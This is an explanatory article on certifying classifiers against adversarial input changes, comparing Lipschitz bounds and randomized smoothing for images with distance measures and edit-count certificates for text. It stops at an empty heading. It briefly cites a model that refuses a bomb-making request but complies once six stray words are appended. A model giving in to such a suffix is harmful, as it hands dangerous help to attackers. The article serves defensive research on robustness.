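# Certifying prompt robustness through embedding space: why text lacks a natural continuous perturbation metric

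## What a robustness certificate promises, and why it works for images

A large language model is a program that reads a text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its token embedding. The model does all later computation on these vectors. A language model can also act as a classifier that sorts prompts into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless.

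Small changes to a prompt can change the output a great deal. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb, then complies when six stray words are added after the same request. Similarly, a change to the pixels that is too faint to see can make an image classifier's correct answer wrong. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, and they developed much of the theory for ruling out such failures while working on images.

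The obvious way to check whether a model withstands small changes to its input is to attack it and count the failures. Adversarial training searches for damaging changes while the model trains and adds the altered inputs to the training data, which helps. But the evidence for any such defence is that particular attacks failed, and this doesn't show that the model withstands changes nobody tested. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points to several defences that looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack.

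A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input in a specified set, called the perturbation set. For images, this set usually contains every image within some distance of the original. If pixel values are real numbers, the set is infinite, so the proof has to rely on a general property of the model rather than a check of each image.

A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that even a confidently wrong answer can be certified as stable. The usual measure of success is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds at a given distance. A missing certificate does not prove that an input is unsafe, because most methods are conservative and may fail to certify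 a safe input. Exact methods exist, but for ordinary networks the exact problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known.

### The Lipschitz certificate

Defining "within some distance" requires a metric, which is a rule d that assigns a number, zero or greater, to any two items. It must meet three conditions: d(x, y) is zero exactly when x and y are identical, d(x, y) equals d(y, x), and d(x, z) never exceeds d(x, y) + d(y, z), which is the triangle inequality. Strings have metrics too, such as edit distance, though distance in meaning is harder to define. A metric for images is easy to define because we can write each image as a vector of pixel values, subtract one vector from the other, and measure the length of the difference. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squares of the differences, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single value.

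Cohen and colleagues calculate that, when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 1.0 lets an attacker move one pixel through its whole range of 255 levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

A classifier computes one score for each class and returns the class with the highest. The margin is the gap between that score and the runner-up's. A wide margin suggests a safe answer, but only if the scores cannot move quickly, and the Lipschitz constant measures how quickly they can move. A score s is L-Lipschitz if

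|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input.

The certificate follows in a few lines. Let the winning score at x exceed every other score by at least a margin m, and let every score be L-Lipschitz. Move to some x′ at distance r. The winning score falls by at most Lr. Any rival rises by at most Lr. So the gap at x′ is at least m − 2Lr, and as long as that number is positive the winner stays the winner. The answer therefore cannot change at any distance below

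R = m / (2L).

The certified radius is the largest distance from an input up to which a certificate holds, and here it is R.

Suppose the top two scores are 0.8 and 0.2, a margin of 0.6. If each score is 2-Lipschitz, the margin can shrink by at most 4 per unit of change in the input. At distance 0.1, the scores could move to 0.6 and 0.4, which doesn't change the answer. At 0.15 they could meet at 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15.

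Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use this argument in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, with a bound on each score separately. Other papers bound the whole vector of scores at once, which is a stronger assumption and gives a slightly larger radius. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the general version, in which the 2 in the denominator becomes √2 for Euclidean distance but stays 2 for the maximum norm. If the constant of 2 in the example applied to the whole vector in Euclidean distance, the radius would be about 0.21. Readers can compare published radii only if they know which constant each paper bounds.

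Finding a useful L is harder than doing the algebra. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but the bound is usually far too pessimistic. A large margin doesn't help when the constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard network around one small photograph, and it falls from 10.2 at the photograph to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph.

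So researchers build networks whose Lipschitz constant is 1 by design. They mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths or the distances between them. Stacking layers that multiply by such matrices therefore doesn't loosen the bound. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the idea to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, its best model for small changes classifies 57.0% of test images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.14. A second model, trained for larger changes, classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4% at radius 1. These are records for the method, and they show how much the guarantee lowers plain accuracy.

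In return, the user gets a deterministic certificate from a single run of the network. But the theorem assumes exact real numbers and computers round, so a program can issue false certificates even though the theorem is correct. Brau and colleagues report that one program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although nearly all of those digits had adversarial examples within that distance.

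### Randomized smoothing

The second method can turn any classifier into a new one, called the smoothed classifier. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the majority answer. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original.

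Lécuyer and colleagues first used this construction to prove robustness, and Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius in 2019. Let p be the probability that the original classifier assigns a noisy copy to the majority class. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every Euclidean distance below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

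A vote over random noise can limit the effect of a deliberate attack because the noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the image, and an attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud. If the shift is small relative to σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Suppose we know only that the original classifier gives the majority answer on some region that holds 90% of the old cloud. The worst case is the region that loses the most of the cloud after the shift. Cohen and colleagues show that this region is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the shift. If it held a fraction p of the old cloud, then after a shift of length r it holds exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the new one.

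In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves the majority class with at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75% of the vote. At a shift of 0.64, this lower bound falls to one half and the guarantee ends. The guarantee cannot extend further, because a classifier with that flat boundary is consistent with everything we know and changes its answer just past 0.64.

With several classes, one can also use the runner-up's probability q, and the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Setting q to its largest possible value, 1 − p, recovers the simpler formula.

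Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing is the Lipschitz argument applied to Φ⁻¹(p), treated as a score that depends on the image. This score is always 1/σ-Lipschitz, even when the underlying classifier's output changes abruptly, which is why smoothing attracts people whose models have no usable Lipschitz constant. In the example, the score starts at 1.28 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it takes a distance of at least 0.64 to reach zero, where the vote is tied.

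Certification takes a lot of computation and carries a small chance of error. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates a lower limit for it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, and accepted at most a 0.1% chance that a reported radius was wrong. Sampling also caps the radius, because the lower limit on p stays below 1 even if every copy gets the same label. With the same 0.1% limit on error, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only about 3.8σ with 100,000.

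Their best ImageNet classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Later work has improved on this mainly by using an image-generating model to clean the noisy copies before classifying them. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested one such system with σ = 0.5 and found 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0. It certified nothing at radius 2.0 because of the cap on sampling. Raising σ to 1.0 raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to 24.0% but lowered it at radius 0.5 to 47.8%, because heavier noise also hides the picture's content.

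At radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet images as the best network with a built-in Lipschitz constant. However, smoothing gives a somewhat weaker guarantee, because its certificates have a known chance of error and the Lipschitz network's do not.

### What images contribute

Neither proof mentions pictures. Both nevertheless rely on properties that images happen to have.

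Once a system has resized its images, they all have the same dimension, so one can subtract any image from any other and add noise to any of them. Images also allow almost arbitrarily small changes. Stored pixel values move in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so an enormous number of different images lie within a radius of 0.15. If the smallest possible change were larger than 0.15, the certificate in the worked example would still be true, but it would cover only the original image.

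Every nearby vector is also a valid image, apart from some clipping at the ends of the pixel range. A photograph of a dog with added noise is still a photograph, and a classifier can learn to label it. Smoothing relies on this because it uses the classifier's predictions on noisy copies. Because nearby vectors are valid images, the region covered by the proof is also practically the same as the set of images an attacker could submit.

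The remaining property is that small changes to an image rarely alter the right answer. If they often did, a classifier that kept its answer fixed would often be wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring how close images of different classes come to each other in the maximum norm. In the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest pair from different classes is 0.212 apart, while the usual attack size is 0.031. For handwritten digits, the figures are 0.737 and 0.1. Across their four datasets, the separation was at least three times the usual attack size after they removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. They also proved that whenever classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every change up to r.

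However, the gap between images in a dataset does not limit what someone can draw in between, so a small alteration can still change the right answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to alter handwritten digits so that people would read a different number. With no pixel changing by more than 0.3, well under half the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, an automated method succeeded on 21% of its attempts. They then tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4 on digits altered within that distance. It agreed with human readers on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of those made by hand. The certificate was still valid, because it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even when the right answer changes.

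Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the metric, since pixel distance only roughly matches what people see. They also prove that a distance that agreed perfectly with human labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour. Certification works for images despite the imperfect metric because the usual radii are small.

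Text lacks these properties. Prompts differ in length, the smallest edit changes a whole symbol, most vectors near a prompt's token embeddings correspond to no text, and one word can reverse the right answer. Delattre and Cao observe that there is no clear notion of a small change to a discrete prompt.

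## Distances between texts and what each leaves out

Text has metrics, the crudest of which is the discrete metric, which puts any two different texts at distance 1 and identical texts at distance 0. Another is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Luo and colleagues treat edit distance as a sound basis for Lipschitz arguments about language models.

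Nobody has found a single text metric that meets two conditions for every task people ordinarily set. First, a small ball around a prompt, meaning all the texts within a small distance of it, must contain other texts. Second, the right answer must stay the same throughout that ball. Pixel distance comes close to meeting these conditions for images.

Each property is easy to get without the others. Under the discrete metric, every ball of radius below 1 contains only the prompt at its center, so the right answer is constant within it for every task. To get small steps, one could use the fact that there are as many finite texts as fractions between 0 and 1, pair them off, and define the distance between two texts as the gap between their fractions. Every text would then have others arbitrarily close to it, but these could be unrelated in content, such as a recipe and a tax form.

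### Is language "non-metrizable"?

In *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe language as a non-metrizable domain, to which Lipschitz continuity does not apply. They propose measuring distances inside the model instead.

A topology fixes which sets of points count as neighbourhoods, without using numbers, and a space is metrizable if some metric produces the same neighbourhoods. Text doesn't come with a topology. The usual default is the discrete topology, in which every text has a neighbourhood to itself, and the discrete metric produces those neighbourhoods. Describing text as non-metrizable is therefore false if taken literally.

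Sun and colleagues use the word more loosely, for spaces on which it is "nontrivial" to construct a metric. Their reasons support the weaker but defensible claim that language has no metric of its own, and that a metric that captures adversarial changes cannot be the same for every task. In their example, a classifier that identifies sentence structure should give the same answer for "I am happy" and "I am sad", but a sentiment classifier should not.

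The example alone does not count against a universal metric, because a metric could put the two sentences far apart. That would cause no problem for the sentiment classifier. The structure classifier would still be accurate, but a certificate for a small radius would not cover the change from one sentence to the other, even though that change is harmless for its task.

Checking whether a text contains a spelling mistake requires different answers for "I am happy" and "I am hapy", counting letters requires different answers for "I am happy" and "I am glad", and copying requires a different output for every text. If a metric placed two prompts close together only when they had the same correct output on all of these tasks, no prompt would have a close neighbour, so small perturbations would be impossible. The same argument would apply to pixel distance if people asked image classifiers to report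 exact pixel values, but they rarely do, whereas they often ask language models to copy, count and proofread text.

### Why continuity rules nothing out

A score s is continuous at a text x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that all texts closer than δ to x have scores within ε of s(x). For images, this condition rules out sudden jumps in the score.

Suppose instead that the distance takes only whole-number values, as edit distance does. If δ = 1/2, the only text closer than δ to x is x itself, so the score does not change. Every function therefore meets the condition at every text and for every tolerance. A classifier that calls a prompt harmful whenever it has an odd number of letters is continuous under such a distance, and so is one that looks up its answers in a random table.

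*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) faces the same obstacle in measuring how sensitive a model is to each token. The natural definition uses an infinitesimal change to the token, but someone who can only submit text cannot make one. The smallest change they can make is to swap the token for its nearest neighbour.

A Lipschitz constant seems to ask for more, since it puts a number on the rate of change. But let s lie between 0 and 1, as a probability does. For any two different texts,

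|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ 1 ≤ d(x, x′).

So every such score is 1-Lipschitz, including that of the odd-letter classifier. The certified radius from the previous section, R = m/(2L), is at most 1/2 because the margin m cannot exceed 1. The certificate is valid but covers only the original prompt.

To cover a single edit, the certified radius R must exceed 1, so the Lipschitz constant L must be below m/2, where m is the margin. With a margin of 0.6, L must be below 0.3 to cover one edit and below 0.03 to cover ten. Certification therefore requires proving that a particular network's constant is small enough relative to its margin. This is possible for text. Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz theorem requires neither images nor a norm, and they describe classifiers whose certified radius is a number of edits.

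*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the number of changed tokens by the length of the prompt, so changing one token in a long prompt is a small step. Continuity under this distance still doesn't constrain a model on prompts of any one length, because every function on them is continuous.

### Five ways to compare the same texts

For a sentiment classifier, a good distance would place the prompt "I am happy" close to "I am hapy", which contains a typing error, and to "I find myself in very good spirits", a longer paraphrase. It would place "I am sad" and "I am not happy" further away because they reverse the sentiment.

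| Compared with "I am happy" | "I am sad" | "I am not happy" | "I am hapy" | "I find myself in very good spirits" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sentiment | changes | changes | same | same |
| Hamming distance, in words | 1 | undefined | 1 | undefined |
| Edit distance, in words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Edit distance, in characters | 4 | 4 | 1 | at least 25 |
| Within a careful synonym list | no | no | no | no |
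| Judged a paraphrase | no | no | yes | yes |

Cosine distance is missing from the table because its values depend on the program that turns the texts into vectors.

**Hamming distance** counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, recommends it for attacks that only substitute tokens. It is undefined when an attack inserts a word such as "not", because the two texts then differ in length. A program can pad the shorter text with blanks, but then adding one word at the front of a 500-word prompt shifts all the others, and the distance can reach 501.

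A typing error can make the Hamming distance between two token sequences undefined, because that distance requires sequences of equal length. A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may have "happy" in its vocabulary but not "hapy", so it has to split the misspelling, perhaps into "hap" and "y". A three-token prompt containing "happy" would then become four tokens long.

**Edit distance** can compare texts of different lengths. The typing error counts as one edit in characters, one in words, and two in tokens if the tokenizer splits it as above, so a radius means little without its unit.

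Measured in word edits, "sad", "not" and the typing error are each one edit away, while the paraphrase is six away. A ball large enough to include the paraphrase also contains every text of six words or fewer, such as "Tell me how to build bombs", because six edits can replace the three original words and add up to three more. A classifier certified on that ball would have to give all those texts the same answer.

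Counting in characters seems to do better here because the typing error is closer than either reversal, but that depends on how these reversals happen to be spelled. "I am unhappy" is also a reversal, and it is only two characters away from the original.

**Synonym lists** specify which words may replace which, without measuring distance. A list might include "glad", "pleased" and "cheerful" as replacements for "happy". The perturbation set is every combination of permitted replacements. It is finite and exactly defined, but it grows quickly with prompt length. With four choices for each word, counting the original, a ten-word prompt has 4¹⁰ variants, or just over a million.

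A careful synonym list for "happy" excludes "sad", but it also excludes typing errors and paraphrases, so a certificate for the list covers neither. A fixed list also ignores context. "Glad" can replace "happy" in "I am happy" but not in "happy birthday".

**Cosine distance** is meant to measure difference in meaning. A sentence encoder, trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, turns each whole text into one vector. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, and cosine distance is one minus that. An advantage of this method is that it can compare texts of any length.

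However, cosine distance is not a metric, as Schubert showed in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021). For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of about 0.29. The two steps add up to about 0.59, but the distance from the first vector to the last is 1. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) gives the general reason. Doubling a small angle more than doubles the cosine distance, and any measure with this property violates the triangle inequality.

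The basic Lipschitz certificate still holds for cosine distance, because its proof doesn't use the triangle inequality. However, the cosine distances of successive edits can't be added to bound the total distance. If each of five edits moves a text's vector by a cosine distance of 0.02, or about 11.5 degrees, the total could be 57 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.46, although the five steps sum to 0.10. Using the angle itself, or the straight-line distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1, avoids this problem. Schubert confirms that both are metrics on directions.

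Neither remedy guarantees a metric on texts, because two different texts can be at distance zero. With word-count vectors, the vectors for "I am happy" and "I am happy I am happy" point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero. A modern encoder that reads only the first few hundred tokens gives identical vectors to long prompts that differ only after that point. If a classifier gives two such texts different scores, it has no Lipschitz constant for this distance, because the difference in scores would have to be at most a multiple of zero.

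Embedding distance can also fail to track meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a test of SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, on a long sentence about grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. Any ball around the original that includes the harmless change therefore also includes the reversal.

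This also happens with other encoders and shorter sentences. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 for similarity, and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Maloyan gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the usual range of cosine distances for testing paraphrases. A limit of 0.1 would have accepted the negated headline under all nine encoders and rejected the paraphrase under six.

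Across a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated as near-equivalent, Cao found that encoders placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated one step lower, they did so about half the time. This accuracy is useful for a search engine, but a robustness certificate has to hold for every text in the ball around the input.

Search needs vectors that reflect topic, while sentiment analysis needs vectors that reflect negation, and retraining an encoder for one may harm the other. Cao therefore proposes reweighting the vector's dimensions only for tasks that depend on negation, which in effect uses a different distance for each kind of task. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, report a compatible result for sentence vectors taken from general language models. Cosine similarity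 between the vectors did not predict how they would perform on particular tasks, because the linguistic information lay in weighted combinations of dimensions, and cosine similarity treats all dimensions alike.

**Judged paraphrase** means asking people, or another language model, whether two texts mean the same thing. It is the only method here that sorts all four altered prompts correctly for sentiment. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025) generate paraphrases to find prompts that keep working when reworded. One paraphrase of a prompt for an object-counting assistant changes "helpful" to "supportive" and "count" to "tally" but keeps the instructions on reasoning and output format.

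Counting the fewest paraphrase steps between two texts turns a yes-or-no judgement of paraphrase into a distance, but small shifts in meaning add up. "Happy" may pass for "content", "content" for "satisfied", and "satisfied" for "not complaining", which no longer implies a good mood. The count is also a whole number, so every function is again continuous under this distance.

Psychologists encountered this difficulty long before language models. In 1977, Tversky questioned whether judged dissimilarity obeys the rules of a metric and suggested that people compare features instead of computing distances. *Respects for Similarity* quotes a later argument by Murphy and Medin that the weight of each feature varies with context and task, so there is no unique answer to how similar two things are. An adaptive version of the method by Wan and colleagues accounts for this variation by learning from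 task results which parts of a prompt are sensitive and giving changes to those parts more weight.

Certification is also difficult because nobody can list all the paraphrases of a prompt or describe them with a formula. Wan and colleagues look for the worst rewording in a sample, which can expose a fragile prompt but cannot prove that a prompt is safe.

### The argument of "The King is Naked"

In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue that research on language took its idea of robustness from research on images, and that the idea doesn't fit language.

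1. On the borrowed definition, a model is robust at a text if its answer stays the same for every vector within a distance ε of the text's embedding. They call this local continuous robustness.
2. Text is discrete, so almost all of those vectors correspond to no word.
3. One can restrict the definition to vectors that do correspond to words, which gives local discrete robustness. But this still covers little more than replacing or deleting single words.
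4. Neither definition ensures that the right answer survives the replacement.
5. A model can therefore be robust in the borrowed sense and still fail on ordinary variations of language.

Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, but the converse is generally false. The word vectors within distance ε are a subset of all the vectors within that distance, so if the answer is constant across all the vectors, it is also constant across the word vectors.

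A small example shows why the converse fails. Let each text be a single word and each embedding a single number, with "good" at 0, "fine" at 1 and no other words nearby. Suppose a model answers "positive" everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.6. Both words within distance 1 of "good" get the answer "positive", so the model has discrete robustness. It lacks continuous robustness because its answer changes between 0.4 and 0.6, where no text has an embedding.

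A proof of continuous robustness is valid for every word replacement inside the ball. However, the proof can fail, or stop at a small radius, because of a vector that corresponds to no word. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that continuous robustness is an ill-posed property for language, but their own proposition seems to support this milder criticism instead.

The objection about single-word changes is harder to answer. A guarantee of robustness around "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice", but it doesn't cover "an enjoyable thriller". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska add that rare words and constructions make up a large share of real language, so sentences outside the ball are common.

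Swapping one word for another with a similar embedding can change the correct answer. Models learn word embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors can be close together. Training a sentiment classifier to give the same answer across a neighbourhood that contains both words would train it to make mistakes.

They propose robustness to linguistic rules in place of the borrowed definition. A rule generates a set of new texts from a text and a task. Applied to "the movie was good", a negation rule might produce "the movie was not good", "a bad film" and "it is false that the movie is good". An oracle, an imagined judge that is always right, rejects any text that doesn't fit the task. The model is robust to the rule if its average performance on the new texts is at most a small amount τ below its usual performance.

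This differs from a certificate in two ways. The right answer may change, in which case the model's answer has to change with it, and the standard is an average over generated texts, so a model can pass while failing on some of them. In practice no oracle exists, so templates or human reviewers have to stand in for it. This is clearly a better test of whether a model understands negation than a ball of vectors, but it doesn't prove robustness.

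Their experiments support the conclusion only in part. They trained small networks on film reviews with interval bound propagation, which computes the range of outputs possible over a region of vectors and trains the network to answer correctly across that range. On negated sentences, ordinary fully connected networks were right 40% of the time and the robustly trained ones 39% or 42%, depending on ε. On reviews with mixed sentiment, robust training lowered accuracy from 47% to below 30%. It raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on negated sentences from 38% to between 47% and 50%, which is still no better than chance.

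The values of ε were 0.001 and 0.01, while the whole set of word vectors was about 3.17 across. Balls that small may contain few neighbouring words or none. So the results show that robustness in tiny regions doesn't teach a model negation, but they are weaker evidence about a certificate that covers real word replacements.

In a separate comparison of 30 networks of each kind, training on linguistic rules raised accuracy on unseen negations only modestly, from 49% to 55%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 90% to 88%. BERT, a larger language model pretrained on a large amount of general text, scored 79% on the negation templates after ordinary training on the reviews.

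### Declaring a set of changes

The best reply is that a certificate doesn't need any metric. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) define the general verification problem as proving that every input that meets a precondition produces an output that meets a postcondition. The precondition could be a ball around an input, but it could also be a list of texts, or every version of a prompt with up to three misspelled words.

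For example, *CluCERT* (2025), a smoothing method for language models, defines its perturbation set as every sentence of the same length that differs from the original in at most d words. A reader can tell exactly which changes the certificate covers without believing that the number of changed words measures meaning. Declaring the set also handles the happy/sad pair, since the developer of a structure classifier can include "I am sad" and the developer of a sentiment classifier can leave it out.

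The reply is logically correct, and every certificate for text relies on it. But it also means that the proof gives no reason to think the declared set is the right one. Someone has to argue separately that the right answer is the same for every text in the set, and that argument must be based on language and the task, because no analysis of the model can establish it. For example, with d = 1, the set that *CluCERT* defines around "I am happy" contains "I am sad". A sentiment classifier with a valid certificate for that set gives both sentences the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them.

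Text distances also lack a common scale. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius as the largest distance up to which a decision holds, which allows a comparison of two image classifiers under the same norm. Certificates for three replaced words, a synonym list and a cosine distance of 0.1 cannot be compared this way. Each may cover texts that the others miss, so a larger number does not mean a safer model.

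Finally, an attacker can use inputs outside the declared set. For images, a change just outside the certified radius is slightly larger than the changes inside it, but a text rewording that most people would call trivial can lie far outside, as the longer paraphrase of "I am happy" does under every word-counting distance above.

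## Certificates that count edits

The most direct way to certify robustness for text is to define a set of allowed edits and prove a guarantee about the strings they produce. Such a proof doesn't involve translating a result about vectors back into one about prompts, so it is the standard for judging embedding methods.

Checking every string in the set is rarely practical. A news article of a few hundred characters can have more than 85,000 neighbours one character edit away and billions two edits away.

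### A Lipschitz constant for edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) applies the Lipschitz argument to edit distance, counted in characters. Its method, LipsLev, works on small convolutional networks, which turn each character into a vector and slide a filter along the sequence to compute a new vector from each window of neighbouring characters. The network then sets negative numbers to zero, sums the vectors from all the windows, and weights the total to get a score for each class.

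A layer's Lipschitz constant requires a distance between inputs and a distance between outputs. Edit distance compares strings, but the layers inside the network handle sequences of vectors, so LipsLev uses an extension called ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, replacing one vector with another adds the length of their difference, and the distance is the smallest possible total. For example, the distance between the sequences (3, 1) and (3, 2, 1) is 2. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the maximum norm measures length, every edit adds 1 and ERP distance equals edit distance.

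The constant for the whole network is a product with one factor per layer:

1. One edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character vector. Its cost is at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
2. A filter has one matrix for each position in its window. Its factor is the sum of the sizes of these matrices, because a changed character appears at every position as the window slides past.
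3. Setting negative numbers to zero and adding up the windows contribute a factor of 1.
4. The last factor is the size of the difference between the final weights of the two classes being compared.

The product, G, limits how fast the margin itself can change, so the 2 in the earlier formula m/(2L) is no longer needed. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1. A margin of 2.3 then certifies every string within two edits. Computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network, about a hundredth of a second.

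This division reduces accuracy substantially. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, an ordinarily trained network reached 87.2% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant of 129, but LipsLev could certify none of its answers. The 1-Lipschitz version reached 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always guessing the more common label.

On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the best 1-Lipschitz network classified 74.80% of articles correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. An exhaustive check at distance 1 found that 62.07% were robust, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the robust articles.

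However, the filter's factor appears to be too small for insertions. Suppose a filter ten characters wide, as in the AG-News networks, subtracts the last character in its window from the first, where "a" has the value 1 and "b" the value 0. The score is then the number of a's that have no other "a" nine places later, and the theorem gives it a constant of 2. In a long text that runs "abababab", every "a" counts. If one "b" is inserted in the middle, four of the a's before it now have another "a" nine places later, so a single edit lowers the score by 4. ERP distance doesn't reflect this change because inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the distance, even though it moves the characters on either side further apart.

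The exhaustive check still supports 38.80% as a lower limit on the share of robust articles. No such check exists at distance 2, so the 13.93% figure depends on the theorem. A larger constant would repair the proof but also shrink the radii.

LipsLev requires no sampling or assumptions about the attacker, but it does not extend to transformers, which current language models are built on. A tokenizer can turn one changed character into several changed tokens, and standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

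### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer, given a suitable kind of noise for text. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses word deletion as the noise. Its smoothed classifier deletes each word in each copy of the input with a fixed probability, then takes the usual majority vote.

Suppose an attacker replaces three words of an article and the deletion rate is 0.9. Deletion removes all three replacements from 0.9³, or about 73%, of the copies. The original article produces the same shortened texts with the same probability, so the votes on the two articles can differ only in the other 27%. If the original vote was 95% to 5%, the leading class keeps at least 68% and its rival gets at most 32%.

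The answer stays the same after r edits if the gap between the top two vote shares exceeds 2(1 − 0.9ʳ). A gap of 0.90 gives a certified radius of five words, since the threshold is 0.82 for five edits and 0.94 for six.

The same radius covers insertions and deletions. If the attacker adds a word, deletion removes it from most copies, and those copies could also have come from the original text. Masking, an older form of smoothing for text, replaces words with a blank marker instead of removing them. This preserves the length of the text, so a masking certificate covers only substitutions.

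Huang and colleagues tested deletion on five datasets with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. On AG-News, accuracy fell from 94.84% to 93.33%, and the median certified radius was two words. On a set of satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, the median radius was eight words, with 92.07% accuracy. A radius of two words covers every one-character edit, because even adding or removing a space changes at most two words. Deletion smoothing therefore certifies at least half of the AG-News articles against all the edits LipsLev considers at distance 1, with far higher accuracy than LipsLev.

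A fixed deletion rate suits some lengths better than others. A rate of 0.9 leaves 25 words of a 250-word review but only two or three words of a short headline. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length so that, above a minimum rate, the expected number of surviving words stays roughly constant. Leaving 25 words of a 1,000-word text requires a rate of 0.975. If the vote is still 95% to 5%, the radius for substitutions rises from five words at a rate of 0.9 to 23 words.

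The proof is harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. AdaptDel therefore checks each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the radius. AdaptDel and a tuned version of it raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier methods, while lowering ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The median number of texts in the certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED experiments on spam, a radius of six words covered about 10³⁹ texts, or between six and seven orders of magnitude per edit. An increase of 30 orders therefore adds only about five words to the radius, and nearly all the added texts are gibberish.

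Deletion certificates hold against every attacker who stays within the radius, including one who knows the method. The only qualification is that the vote shares are estimates, which the experiments made from 4,000 copies of each text at 95% confidence.

### Worst-case bounds for a language model

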